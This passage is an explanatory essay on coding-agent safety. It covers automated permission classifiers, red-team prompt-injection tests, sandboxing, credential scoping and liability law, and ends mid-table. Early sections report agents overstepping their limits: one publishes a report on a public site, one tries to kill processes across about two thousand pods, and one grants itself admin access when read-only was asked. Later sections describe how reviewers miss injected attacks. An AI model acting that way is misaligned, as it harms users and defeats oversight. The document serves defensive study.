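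Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier blocked agents in three incidents at its own offices. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic picked these examples, so they aren't evidence of how often the classifier succeeds, but they show that an agent can do serious damage while trying to help.

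### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

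Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks Anthropic had used to make improvements, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the classifier can handle new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so Anthropic rightly warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

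| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, average | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode | 19.03% |

Auto mode's perfect score is weak evidence that it works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The comparison between the two OpenAI modes is better evidence for automated review, since attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

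### When the user's request is vague

Most of these figures come from companies that sell the reviewers. An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, is much less favourable. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Each task had definite limits on what the agent was allowed to change, but the request often didn't state them. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded those limits.

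In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. When the researchers changed the request to allow deleting only the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action.

Yang and colleagues then replayed all the recorded actions with the limits stated.

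| Reviewer | Out-of-bounds actions approved, limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, and reduced them for Claude Code only because the model refused to give a verdict on second-stage requests. Claude Code counts a missing verdict as a block. Clearer requests also improved the agents' own behavior. When each agent repeated all the tasks with the limits stated in the request, none proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs.

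The test included only 24 out-of-bounds actions for Claude Code, and its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions. The test used the classifier that runs from the user's machine, but Anthropic's servers now do the review in many sessions, so the exact percentages may not hold for every user.

These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's study. A command that sends passwords to a stranger looks dangerous whatever the user asked for, but deleting old files is only wrong if they belong to somebody else. The user often knows who owns the files, but the reviewer doesn't. Automated review therefore still leaves the developer an important part of the security operator's job, saying in advance what the agent may touch.

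### Better than an average user

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". How much it helps a developer depends on what they did before. Someone who used bypass mode gains a reviewer where there was none, and someone who approved prompts out of habit probably gains too. For people who carefully check every action, Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, so a sizeable minority may have been more careful. The August default applied to both kinds of user unless they had chosen a mode themselves.

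A reviewer can also catch more dangerous actions than the average user and still not be safe enough. The total harm depends on how many dangerous actions agents attempt, what share gets through, and how much damage each one does. In the tester study, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, so an agent would have to attempt about eight times as many in auto mode for the same number to get through. That is a large margin, but auto mode also encourages people to leave agents working for hours, and a single missed command can delete a production database.

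Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, so we can't tell from this figure how often agents attempt dangerous actions in ordinary work or how much harm the classifier prevented.

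### Who is responsible when the reviewer is wrong

In the disputes over trust dialogs, vendors could point to something the user had accepted. That argument is weaker when a vendor's model approves a harmful command, because the user may never have seen the command. The user may not have chosen automated review either, since a developer can end up in auto mode just by seeing a notice at the start of one session and taking no action.

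The vendor also sets the policy. At launch, Anthropic cited pushing directly to a project's main branch as an example of what the classifier blocks. Its current documentation lists pushing to the working repository's default branch among the actions allowed by default, subject to checks on the push's contents. There may be good reasons for the change, but a developer who learned the rules in March would now be wrong about this one.

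Both companies warn users not to rely completely on the reviewer. Anthropic's documentation says auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says much the same about Auto-review. These warnings are honest and useful, but they don't settle who should bear the loss. A fair starting point would be to hold the vendor responsible when its reviewer approves an action that the vendor's own published rules require it to block. The user should be responsible for actions they specifically requested, or that ran because of an exception they added.

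Vague requests are harder to judge. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a request to delete "old files" doesn't authorise deleting a colleague's, and a reviewer that allows it has made a mistake, even if the user should also have been clearer. Yang and colleagues show how much clarity helps.

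Employers can also misjudge what they control. Anthropic explains that a developer's exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary block rules for the classifier. A company that wants a firm limit has to put a deny rule in its managed settings, which stops the action before it reaches the classifier.

### Anthropic's advice for high-stakes work

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic says, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". A study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands gives some reason to doubt this advice. The advice makes more sense for someone who knows the system, has something to lose, and sees only a few prompts, but the study didn't test anyone like that.

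Developers can keep some decisions for themselves without returning to Manual mode. An ask rule makes Claude Code request approval for chosen commands even in auto mode, so a developer could require a prompt for each deployment and leave routine commands to the classifier. The rule matches the command as written, so the developer has to anticipate which commands will need approval.

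## The view that the agent's reach should be limited from the start

A limit enforced by the operating system applies to the file or network connection that a command tries to open, so unlike an ask rule, it works no matter how the agent writes the command. Supporters of such limits argue that every reviewer, human or model, sometimes approves the wrong action, so developers should limit the possible damage in advance.

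### Why access matters even with a good reviewer

Better review reduces the share of dangerous actions that run, but not the damage each one does. Restricting the agent's access reduces that damage. For example, a command that cannot connect to the production database cannot delete it, even if the reviewer approved the command.

Technical limits also fail for different reasons than reviewers do. Planted text can mislead a model, and a vague request can make it guess, but neither changes which folders the operating system lets a program open. But sandboxes have bugs too, and developers can misconfigure them.

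Security guidance and research support this view. OWASP tells developers to run agents in containers, virtual machines or similar environments, to block network access that the task doesn't need, and to keep production credentials out of development. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and finds that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the unsolved research problems.

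Some vendors also hold this view. Zed, which makes a code editor with an open-source agent, turned sandboxing on for all users in version 1.14. Zed argues that nobody can yet rely on an agent to work out what its user would want, and that rules about command text are no substitute, because an agent can get the same result with a differently worded command. The first goal that OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* lists for the company's own use of Codex is to "keep the agent inside clear technical boundaries".

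Developers can limit an agent's reach and still review its actions. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that approval determines whether an action can run without confirmation, while sandboxing limits which resources it can use once it runs. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code's sandbox and auto mode work independently and can be combined. The disagreement is mostly about which protection developers should get by default.

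### Limits on writing files

When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the operating system checks that each file the command tries to change is in a permitted folder. The permitted folders are usually the project folder and some temporary space. Anthropic notes that the check also covers any other program the command starts.

This stops a mistaken command from deleting a client's project in the next folder or changing the settings the developer's shell loads at login. Codex and Zed also make Git's own data read-only, because an agent that could change it might make Git run a program later, outside the sandbox.

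The project stays writable, so the agent can still ruin the work it was asked to do. It can also leave harmful code there that runs only when the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes several variants of this problem and recommends reviewing the diff before committing, which leaves part of the security work to the user.

Many sandboxes also cover fewer of an agent's tools than the name suggests. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, while the built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run outside it under permission rules. Zed's sandbox covers its terminal and web-fetching tools but not its editing tool.

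### Limits on reading files

Limiting what an agent can write doesn't stop it from reading secrets. By default, several agents let a sandboxed command read an SSH key that it can't change. The blog Arrange Act Assert calls this the part of Claude Code's sandbox that people miss, and advises blocking access to credentials first.

Vendors have a practical reason for not limiting which files an agent can read. Compilers, package managers and test programs load files from all over the machine, and a sandbox that blocks one of those files breaks the tool. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes one way to handle this, a setting called Workspace that users of the Cursor editor have been able to choose since 1 October 2026. With this setting, the agent asks before reading outside the project. On a Mac or Linux machine, sandboxed commands can read only the project, the system files that common tools need,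 and any folders the user adds.

Even this setting leaves secrets inside the project exposed, including any in a `.env` file. Developers can exclude such files by name. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example for Codex that lets the agent edit a project but denies it access to every file ending in `.env`. If the program under test needs those secrets to start, the developer has to supply harmless test values instead.

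### Limits on the network

To leak a secret, a command has to read it and then send it somewhere. Blocking the network therefore prevents leaks even from files that the command can read. It also stops the agent from downloading a malicious package or deleting data on a remote server.

Anthropic argued in its October 2025 documentation that a sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

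Codex and Copilot CLI restrict commands in nearly opposite ways. Codex lets sandboxed commands read almost any file but blocks their network access. When a Copilot CLI user turns on its sandbox, commands lose access to most of the home directory but keep the internet. Codex's approach protects more secrets as long as the network stays off. Once a user approves a network connection for a command, everything the command can read is at risk. Copilot CLI's approach protects keys elsewhere on the laptop but not the passwords in the project.

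An allow-list is a compromise that opens the network only to named sites. Cursor's default list includes the main package registries, GitHub and many other development sites, so an agent can install a library without access to the whole internet. But the list doesn't restrict what a command does on those sites. Anyone can publish a package on a public registry, and code-hosting sites accept uploads from millions of users.

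Limits on commands also don't stop the agent from sending what it reads to the model provider, since the model can't work without that text. Web search can also fall outside these limits. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this reduces exposure to prompt injection, but users should still treat the results as untrusted.

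### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives programs their own files and processes but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system and usually provides a stronger boundary. A developer can isolate the whole agent in either one, including its built-in tools and any MCP servers that run there.

The main advantage of a sandbox is that it can keep the developer's home directory out of the agent's reach. Docker, which makes container software, offers a sandbox for Cursor that doesn't load the developer's personal settings. Cursor runs there in bypass mode by default, which means it doesn't ask for approval before acting. That is reasonable if the sandbox contains only a copy of the project, because a bad command can then do much less damage.

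Running the agent in a container does little good if the developer then copies in everything the agent might need. OpenAI warns that when Codex has unrestricted access within a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's own login, and it recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. A container connected to the developer's real project folder also doesn't protect the files in that folder.

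### Separate credentials for the agent

A sandbox controls what a program can do on the laptop, but a cloud provider has no reason to check whether a request came from a sandbox. The provider carries out any request that has a valid token, so limiting damage to remote systems requires limiting the token.

OWASP recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. A token that expires in fifteen minutes is of little use to somebody who finds it a week later, but an agent can delete a database with it in seconds. Protecting against the agent's own mistakes therefore requires a token that doesn't permit deleting that database. The developer might create one that can only read data, or one that works only on a test system.

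Vendors can also keep the real credential away from the agent:

- **Removing it before the agent starts.** In Codex's cloud service, secrets that the user has configured are available while the environment is being prepared. OpenAI removes them before the agent begins work.
- **Adding it outside the sandbox.** In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the virtual machine holds a short-lived credential for that session only. Anthropic runs a proxy, a server that relays requests, which adds the developer's GitHub credential after the request has left the machine. The proxy also refuses to delete branches.
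- **Using a placeholder on the laptop.** GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes a similar method for Copilot CLI. Sandboxed commands receive fake Git credentials, and a local proxy replaces them with the real ones for approved destinations.

These methods make credentials harder to steal, but the last two still let the agent use them, so an agent that can push code through a proxy can also push bad code. GitHub's placeholders cover only its own logins and the environment variables that the user selects, so a cloud key in an ordinary file is not replaced. If the user approves running a command outside the sandbox, the command gets the real values.

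A narrower token may be the most useful protection against losing production data, but it is also among the least automatic. A developer working alone usually has to find out which permissions the task needs, create the token, and replace it when it expires.

### Changes that the developer can undo

Another way to limit damage is to make it reversible. The simplest method is to commit work to Git before starting the agent, so that the developer can restore the committed files afterwards. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode when a folder has no version control. Git can't restore files that the developer has never committed, such as a local database or a `.env` file, so these can still be lost for good.

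Caper, the system from *Shall We Approve?* that judges commands by their effects, offers a more complete method. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container before each command, then runs the command with the network off. If its approver objects to the effects, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The benefit of limiting the agent's reach is clearest when the text of a command reveals little about what it will do. In one of the study's examples, a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent runs `make clean && make`. In one project this does what the user asked, but another project defines `clean` to delete the source code and the repository's history. An approver that sees only the command cannot tell which will happen.

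In a test with harmful behavior hidden inside a project's tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of harmless tasks that were otherwise identical to the dangerous ones. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the others. Both tests measured the whole system, including an approver with unusually good evidence, so they don't show how much the ability to undo changes would achieve alone.

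A snapshot cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password, so Caper blocks the network while a command runs. The method therefore suits builds and file changes much better than deployments, which are meant to change something elsewhere.

### One mistaken command in three settings

Suppose the developer with the failing test asks the agent to reset the test database. The agent runs the project's `./reset-db.sh` script, which deletes a folder of sample data and then empties whichever database is named in the project's settings. The developer was investigating a customer's problem yesterday and left the settings pointing at the production database, so the script empties that one.

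With full access, the script deletes the sample data and empties the production database. The developer can restore the sample data from Git, but can recover the customers' records only if somebody kept a recent backup.

**In a sandbox without network access**, the script still deletes the sample data, because the folder is inside the project. It then fails to connect to the database, so the customers' records survive. The agent may ask to run the same script outside the sandbox. An approval prompt that shows only `./reset-db.sh` gives the developer little reason to refuse, and approving the request leads to the first outcome. The sandbox still helps because the failed connection gives the developer a chance to ask why a test script needed the network.

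When the script runs in a sandbox that holds a production token and allows network access to the database, which other tests need, it empties the production database just as it did with full access. The sandbox protects the developer's other projects and keys, but the database server accepts the script's request because the token is valid. A token limited to the test database would have prevented the loss in all three settings.

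The third setting doesn't require unusual choices. Cursor's default network list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers the addresses where Google's cloud services receive requests. A developer who keeps a powerful Google Cloud token where the agent can reach it could lose a production system even with the sandbox on and at its standard settings.

### What the vendors ship

The table shows the default settings for six agents on a developer's own machine. Vendors change these settings often, so each row is dated, and any entry from a different date has its own. The entry on what Codex can read comes from Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), and the one on Copilot's approvals comes from GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. The entry for Google's Antigravity is the least certain because it relies on a personal blog post, Vayghan's *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for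 AI Agents*.

| Agent | Default approval mode | Sandbox | Network access for commands | Files outside the project | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The user approves requests to leave the sandbox | On | Off | Readable (31 August 2026) | OpenAI, June 2026; Vaughan |
| Claude Code | Automated review | Off | No technical block; the classifier reviews requests | File tools ask the first time; no technical block on commands | Anthropic, 24 November 2026 |
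| Cursor | Automated review, as the recommended default | On for shell commands where possible | Limited to an allow-list | Readable | Cursor, 24 November 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | The user approves edits, destructive commands and web addresses (August 2026) | Off | No technical block; asks about addresses it detects | Asks about paths it detects; no technical block | GitHub, 24 November 2026; GitHub |
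| Antigravity | Unclear | Off | No sandbox block | No sandbox block | Vayghan, May 2026 |
| Zed | The user approves requests to leave the sandbox | On | Off | Mostly readable | Zed, August 2026 |

Three of the six agents start with a sandbox, and all three let sandboxed commands read files outside the project. Their main protection for secrets is therefore the network limit. Cursor's limit is the loosest because its list of allowed sites already contains many entries.

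Claude Code and Copilot CLI rely on a person or a program noticing a risky request. GitHub says Copilot enforces its default limits on paths and web addresses by looking for them in the text of a command, and that it can miss some. A sandbox enforced by the operating system would instead apply when the command tried to reach a file or address.

The protection a sandbox provides depends on the coding agent. When turned on, Antigravity's sandbox blocks network access, while Copilot CLI's leaves the internet open. Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy but lets commands read the entire computer except for certain folders, according to the documentation from May 2026.

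The available limits also depend on the developer's operating system. In June 2026, Claude Code's built-in sandbox didn't support Windows directly, so Windows users needed a Linux environment inside Windows or another form of isolation. If Zed can't create a sandbox on Linux, it may run the command without one and show a warning in the output. Codex is stricter about a related problem. Vaughan reports that since version 0.150.0, its sandbox has blocked access to a path when it can't determine whether a rule permits it.

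### The cost of a sandbox

Sandboxes can interfere with ordinary work. Installing a package requires network access. Committing code requires writing to Git's data, which Zed's sandbox blocks under every setting. Some programs don't work through the proxies that filter network traffic. Vaughan warns Codex users on Linux that stricter path handling may cause new errors after an upgrade.

Configuration also causes problems. The Codex example that protects `.env` files takes 17 lines of settings. In July 2026 this feature was still in beta and didn't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any loaded configuration file contained an older setting, Codex used the old system and ignored the new default, so a developer could write a rule to protect a password file and not get the protection. In Copilot CLI, blocking `.env` before the file exists may create a folder with that name.

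Even a sensible preset can fail. The Cursor forum thread *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* describes permission prompts for sites that were already on the default list. A reply confirms the problem and explains that the agent was requesting general network access without information about which sites the list allowed.

Developers who keep running into these obstacles can turn the sandbox off. When a command fails, Copilot CLI offers to disable the sandbox for the rest of the session, unless an employer's managed settings forbid it. A user who only wants to get past one blocked download can therefore remove the limits on everything the agent does afterward in that session.

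Supporters reply that a good preset handles most work and removes more interruptions than it causes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says sandboxed commands need fewer permission prompts because they are safer by default. OpenAI's internal figures, in which the sandbox handled about 93% of actions, support this.

The remaining 7% can still be a nuisance, since a developer whose agent takes 300 actions in a day would get about 22 requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's Auto-review can handle such requests, and Cursor similarly combines a sandbox with automated review. The figures come from a company whose staff know Codex well and have colleagues to maintain its settings, so a solo developer with an unusual set of tools might see many more interruptions.

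The objection is therefore a better reason to improve presets than to leave the sandbox off. A vendor can test presets with common package managers and programming languages once, while each user who starts with no sandbox has to learn that one exists and then solve the same problems alone. Presets help less with credentials, because a vendor can't know which of a developer's tokens opens a test system and which opens production.

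### What would make developers grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right and checks it | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why | 35% |
| Bounded: works within permissions and safeguards | 34% |
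| Reversible: lets them limit or undo mistakes | 19% |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action", which is close to the argument for a sandbox.

Of the 90 developers who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Having to choose just one thing may explain part of the gap. Developers may also think of limits mainly as a condition for letting an agent work alone, and those who already let it do so may feel less need for them.

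The 34% doesn't directly measure support for technical limits, because Wu and colleagues counted approval checkpoints as a way of keeping an agent bounded and put sandboxes in the reversible group with rollback. Some developers in the 34% may have wanted better prompts rather than fewer. The researchers' advice to vendors includes both previews of what an action will change and ways to undo it, so that developers don't have to catch every problem before approving.

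## The view that employers, platforms and the law should carry more of the burden

Previews and undo functions help developers who manage their own agents, but the work still takes time and knowledge. Supporters of a fourth view argue, mainly on grounds of cost, that more of it should go to organisations that can do it once for many people: employers, the platforms that host code and plugins, and vendors. They want the law to push those that would not act unprompted.

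### The cheapest cost avoider

From the 1960s onwards, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, contrast this idea with the older rule of negligence, which depends on whether somebody failed to take a precaution worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand effectively expressed negligence as a formula, B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If spending €100 would remove a 1% chance of losing €50,000, the expected loss is €500, so skipping the precaution is negligent.

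A court that applies this formula has to estimate all three numbers after the event. In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed the simpler question of who was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and then to act on it. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, pays whether or not the precaution was worth taking, so it has a reason to work that out in advance. The test depends on knowledge and control as well as the cost of the precaution. Somebody who could fix a problem in a minute is not the cheapest cost avoider if they have no way to learn of it.

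Calabresi wanted to keep three kinds of cost low together: the cost of accidents and precautions, the hardship when a loss falls on somebody who can't absorb it, and the expense of running the legal system. A manufacturer can reduce the hardship by raising its prices slightly, so that all its customers share the losses of a few.

Pardolesi and Tassone describe a Venice court that used this reasoning in 2003. A pupil was badly hurt falling against the glass wall of a school gym during a lesson, and the school began using unbreakable glass only afterwards. The court put the cost on the party best able to control the risk, because the pupil could have done nothing except perhaps skip the class. A developer who must either accept an unclear dialog or work without the agent is in a somewhat similar position, though usually with more options.

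Legal writing on AI tends to apply the argument to model makers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses usually find model makers to be the least-cost avoiders. Operators can still reduce harm, but they can do less as models become more autonomous and as makers know more than operators do. The paper is about catastrophes, so its conclusion only partly applies to smaller harms such as a deleted database.

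*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar standard based on each actor's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterwards. The actor best able to prevent harm may not have the resources to remedy it. For example, a freelancer may be the person best placed to keep a client's password safe but have no money to compensate the client for a leak.

### A default, a plugin and a password

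Claude Code's trust dialog, in the version that Adversa AI tested, started a project's MCP servers without mentioning them. A developer can prevent this with one settings file. If a million developers each spent ten minutes learning about the file and installing it, that would take about 167,000 hours. If five of the vendor's engineers spent two months on a better dialog, that would take about 1,600 hours. People who want the servers would then have to switch them on, which would add at most 17,000 hours at a minute each. These numbers are invented, but the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if they were far off. The vendor is clearly the cheapest cost avoider here, because its fix would take much less time overall and it also knows what its software does after the user presses Enter.

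The attacker is to blame for a malicious plugin, but victims can rarely find the attacker or recover any money. Of the remaining parties, the marketplace that distributes the plugin is usually best placed to act. It has the files before any user does, receives complaints from all users, and can withdraw the plugin from all of them at once. By contrast, a developer sees only a name, a description and perhaps a download count.

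The marketplace still can't judge whether a particular developer needs the plugin, or which passwords the plugin will be able to reach on that developer's laptop. If the developer copies an MCP server straight from a stranger's repository, no marketplace checks it.

The developer is mostly better placed than the vendor to deal with a production password in a project folder. The vendor can't tell from the password alone whether it opens a live customer database or a practice copy, but the developer usually knows. Heaton advises keeping production credentials in a secrets manager, a program that stores passwords and supplies them when needed, and leaving only development credentials on laptops. In a company, the employer may be able to do this even more easily, because whoever runs the database can decide not to give its password to laptops.

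When a coding agent leaks a database password, parties other than the developer can prevent part of the harm with little effort. The agent's vendor can stop it from reading files named `.env`, the code host can refuse an upload that contains the password, and the database provider can make the password expire. It therefore makes more sense to ask who could best have prevented each step than to look for one party responsible for the whole leak.

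### What employers can enforce

According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, an administrator's managed settings in Claude Code take precedence over settings at every other level, so neither a developer's own settings nor those in a cloned project can override them. In a few security-sensitive cases, a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

A ten-line sample policy in Anthropic's documentation blocks the agent from reading the project's `.env` file and anything in its `secrets` folder, turns off bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from any other source. That last setting cancels a developer's overly broad `curl *` rule and any allow rule that a stranger put in a repository. It also cancels a developer's rule requiring a prompt before each deployment, so the administrator has to write that rule for everyone. A company also needs a sandbox if it wants to stop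 every program the agent starts from opening `.env`.

Other vendors offer similar controls. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators stop Copilot CLI and VS Code from skipping permission prompts. The setting applies to people who get their Copilot Business or Enterprise licence through the company's account. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* explains that on Windows, macOS and Linux, a company policy overrides the editor's default, the user's preference and the project's settings.

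Each of these controls covers only one product. Snyk found that many developers run more than one AI coding tool, so an employer that restricts Claude Code may leave a second agent on the same laptop unrestricted.

Employers also control things that developers can't change from their laptops. *Balancing speed and safety*, a framework from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies to keep a list of approved MCP servers and to give each server its own limited credential instead of the developer's. It also recommends scanning all code for secrets before it reaches production, and doing that scan first because it needs the fewest resources and catches a serious kind of mistake. Under the framework, any critical finding would stop the release. AWS sells a coding agent, Kiro, and the services that run such checks, but most of the advice works with other companies' tools.

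The same framework warns against sending every change to a person, because reviewers start approving by reflex, and against checks so irritating that teams find ways around them. An employer can therefore create approval fatigue on a larger scale than any single agent does.

### Developers without an administrator

GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) shows how protections for companies can miss individuals. Since 2 September, administrators have been able to list files that Copilot must not use as context in its app or terminal version, but only if they are Copilot Business or Enterprise customers. A freelancer on an individual plan may keep the same kinds of password file as a company's developers, and must protect them another way.

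The size of this group depends on how one counts it. In one 2026 survey, 32.5% of respondents described themselves as freelance or independent developers, while Stack Overflow found that 10.5% of its respondents worked alone. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a freelancer may spend years on a client's team, using a laptop the client manages. A developer at an eight-person company may have an employer but nobody with time to write a policy.

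Individual developers lack some protections because of price and others because they don't know about them. They can already use Claude Code's managed settings and Codex's block on `.env` files, so the main obstacle is learning that these features exist and configuring them correctly. A vendor could remove much of that obstacle by shipping the sample policy as a ready-made option for individuals, or as the default. Copilot's content exclusions also require the right plan.

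Contract work also puts control and loss with different people. If a freelancer's agent leaks a client's password, the client suffers most of the damage but has no authority over the freelancer's laptop. But the client can issue a short-lived credential with narrower access, which limits the damage whatever software the freelancer runs.

### What platforms can block for everyone

A code host can protect people who have no administrator, because every upload passes through its servers. Secret scanning searches code for strings that look like passwords, keys or tokens. Push protection blocks an upload that contains one, before the secret enters the project's history. GitHub made push protection for public repositories available to all users in 2023 and began switching it on by default in 2024, so it also protects developers who have never heard of it.

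Package registries and plugin marketplaces have comparable powers to protect other people, which individual developers lack. The Python Package Index can quarantine a suspicious project so that nobody can install it while staff investigate. When Microsoft confirms that a VS Code extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the marketplace, and VS Code uninstalls it from users' machines.

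Platforms can also make some secrets unnecessary. The Python Package Index lets a project's build service publish new versions with a token that expires within minutes, so the maintainer doesn't have to keep a permanent publishing password on a laptop. This protects the project better than asking maintainers to guard the password.

GitHub extended its protections several times in 2026. Havens (2026) explained why on the company's blog, in *Secret protection must scale with software*, arguing that products which speed up programming should do a larger share of the work of keeping the resulting code safe. That is hard to reconcile with GitHub's position on bug reports, which leaves the user responsible for deciding what to trust. Most of the new features fall between the two positions, because GitHub builds the protection but someone else has to turn it on, pay for it or both.

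In May, GitHub (2026) made a feature generally available that lets coding agents scan for secrets before committing code, but it works only in repositories with GitHub's paid Secret Protection product. In October, GitHub introduced a model that reads the surrounding code to find passwords with no recognisable format (*Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection*, 2026). GitHub automatically moved existing customers with AI-detected password alerts to the new model at no extra charge. Using the model to block uploads was still in private preview. Blocking requires a paid security product on a Team or Enterprise Cloud plan, an administrator must enable it, and GitHub plans to charge for checks even when they block nothing.

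On 17 November, GitHub added checks for secrets to its Copilot security review, which is also available to individuals. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ пишет код, ИИ за собой подтирает* that the preview combines a model with patterns for more than 500 types of secret, developed with over 150 partners. Developers can run it themselves or have an agent run it before finishing a task. It needs no additional plan, but it is off by default, uses paid credits and examines only current changes, so it would miss a password committed last year.

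Other additions detect problems without preventing them. In November, GitHub (2026) began a public preview that searches the logs of automated builds for secrets after the builds have finished. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026), its AI scan for vulnerabilities in proposed changes is advisory and cannot block a merge. It also skips changes that come from forks, which are copies of a project under another account. Strangers usually contribute to open-source projects through forks, so the scan doesn't help the maintainers who have the most reason to want a second opinion.

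A late alert still has some value, because the developer can cancel the password. Antipov points out that deleting it from the code is not enough, since somebody may already have copied it.

### What the contracts say

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that contractual agreement transfers responsibility for safe use to the end user and leaves the provider answerable only for serious bugs. A tool that works as advertised, as far as it can, has not failed just because the user expected something else. On this reading, the wording of the advertising matters, because a vendor that describes its agent as safe to leave running overnight has promised more than one that calls it an experimental tool.

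Standard terms have generally favoured the vendor. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 required users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. They capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 had a similar cap based on six months of fees. For somebody paying $20 a month, the caps would be $240 and $120. GitHub's general terms have long excluded liability for lost data. Vendors often revise such terms, and local law may override them, so a developer who suffers a loss would need to check the version in force at the time.

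A duty to review output works poorly for agents. It made sense when a chatbot produced text and the user decided whether to use it. An agent's command may already have deleted a folder before the user has any output to review, and when review is automated, the vendor's own model approves the command.

The economic problem with these caps is that they don't depend on who could have prevented the harm. The vendor pays at most $240 whether the cause was a confusing default or a password the user carelessly left in a folder. As supporters of the caps can argue, a $20 subscription can't carry unlimited liability for every database its users might connect to, but a cap could be higher for failures within the vendor's control. Vendors accept some risks when customers demand it. AWS, for example, offers Kiro subscribers an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

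### What European product law requires

Two EU laws from 2024 limit how far software makers can leave security to their customers. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products with digital elements, including software that runs on a laptop. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for certain harms if it is defective.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
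|---|---|---|
| Main dates | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
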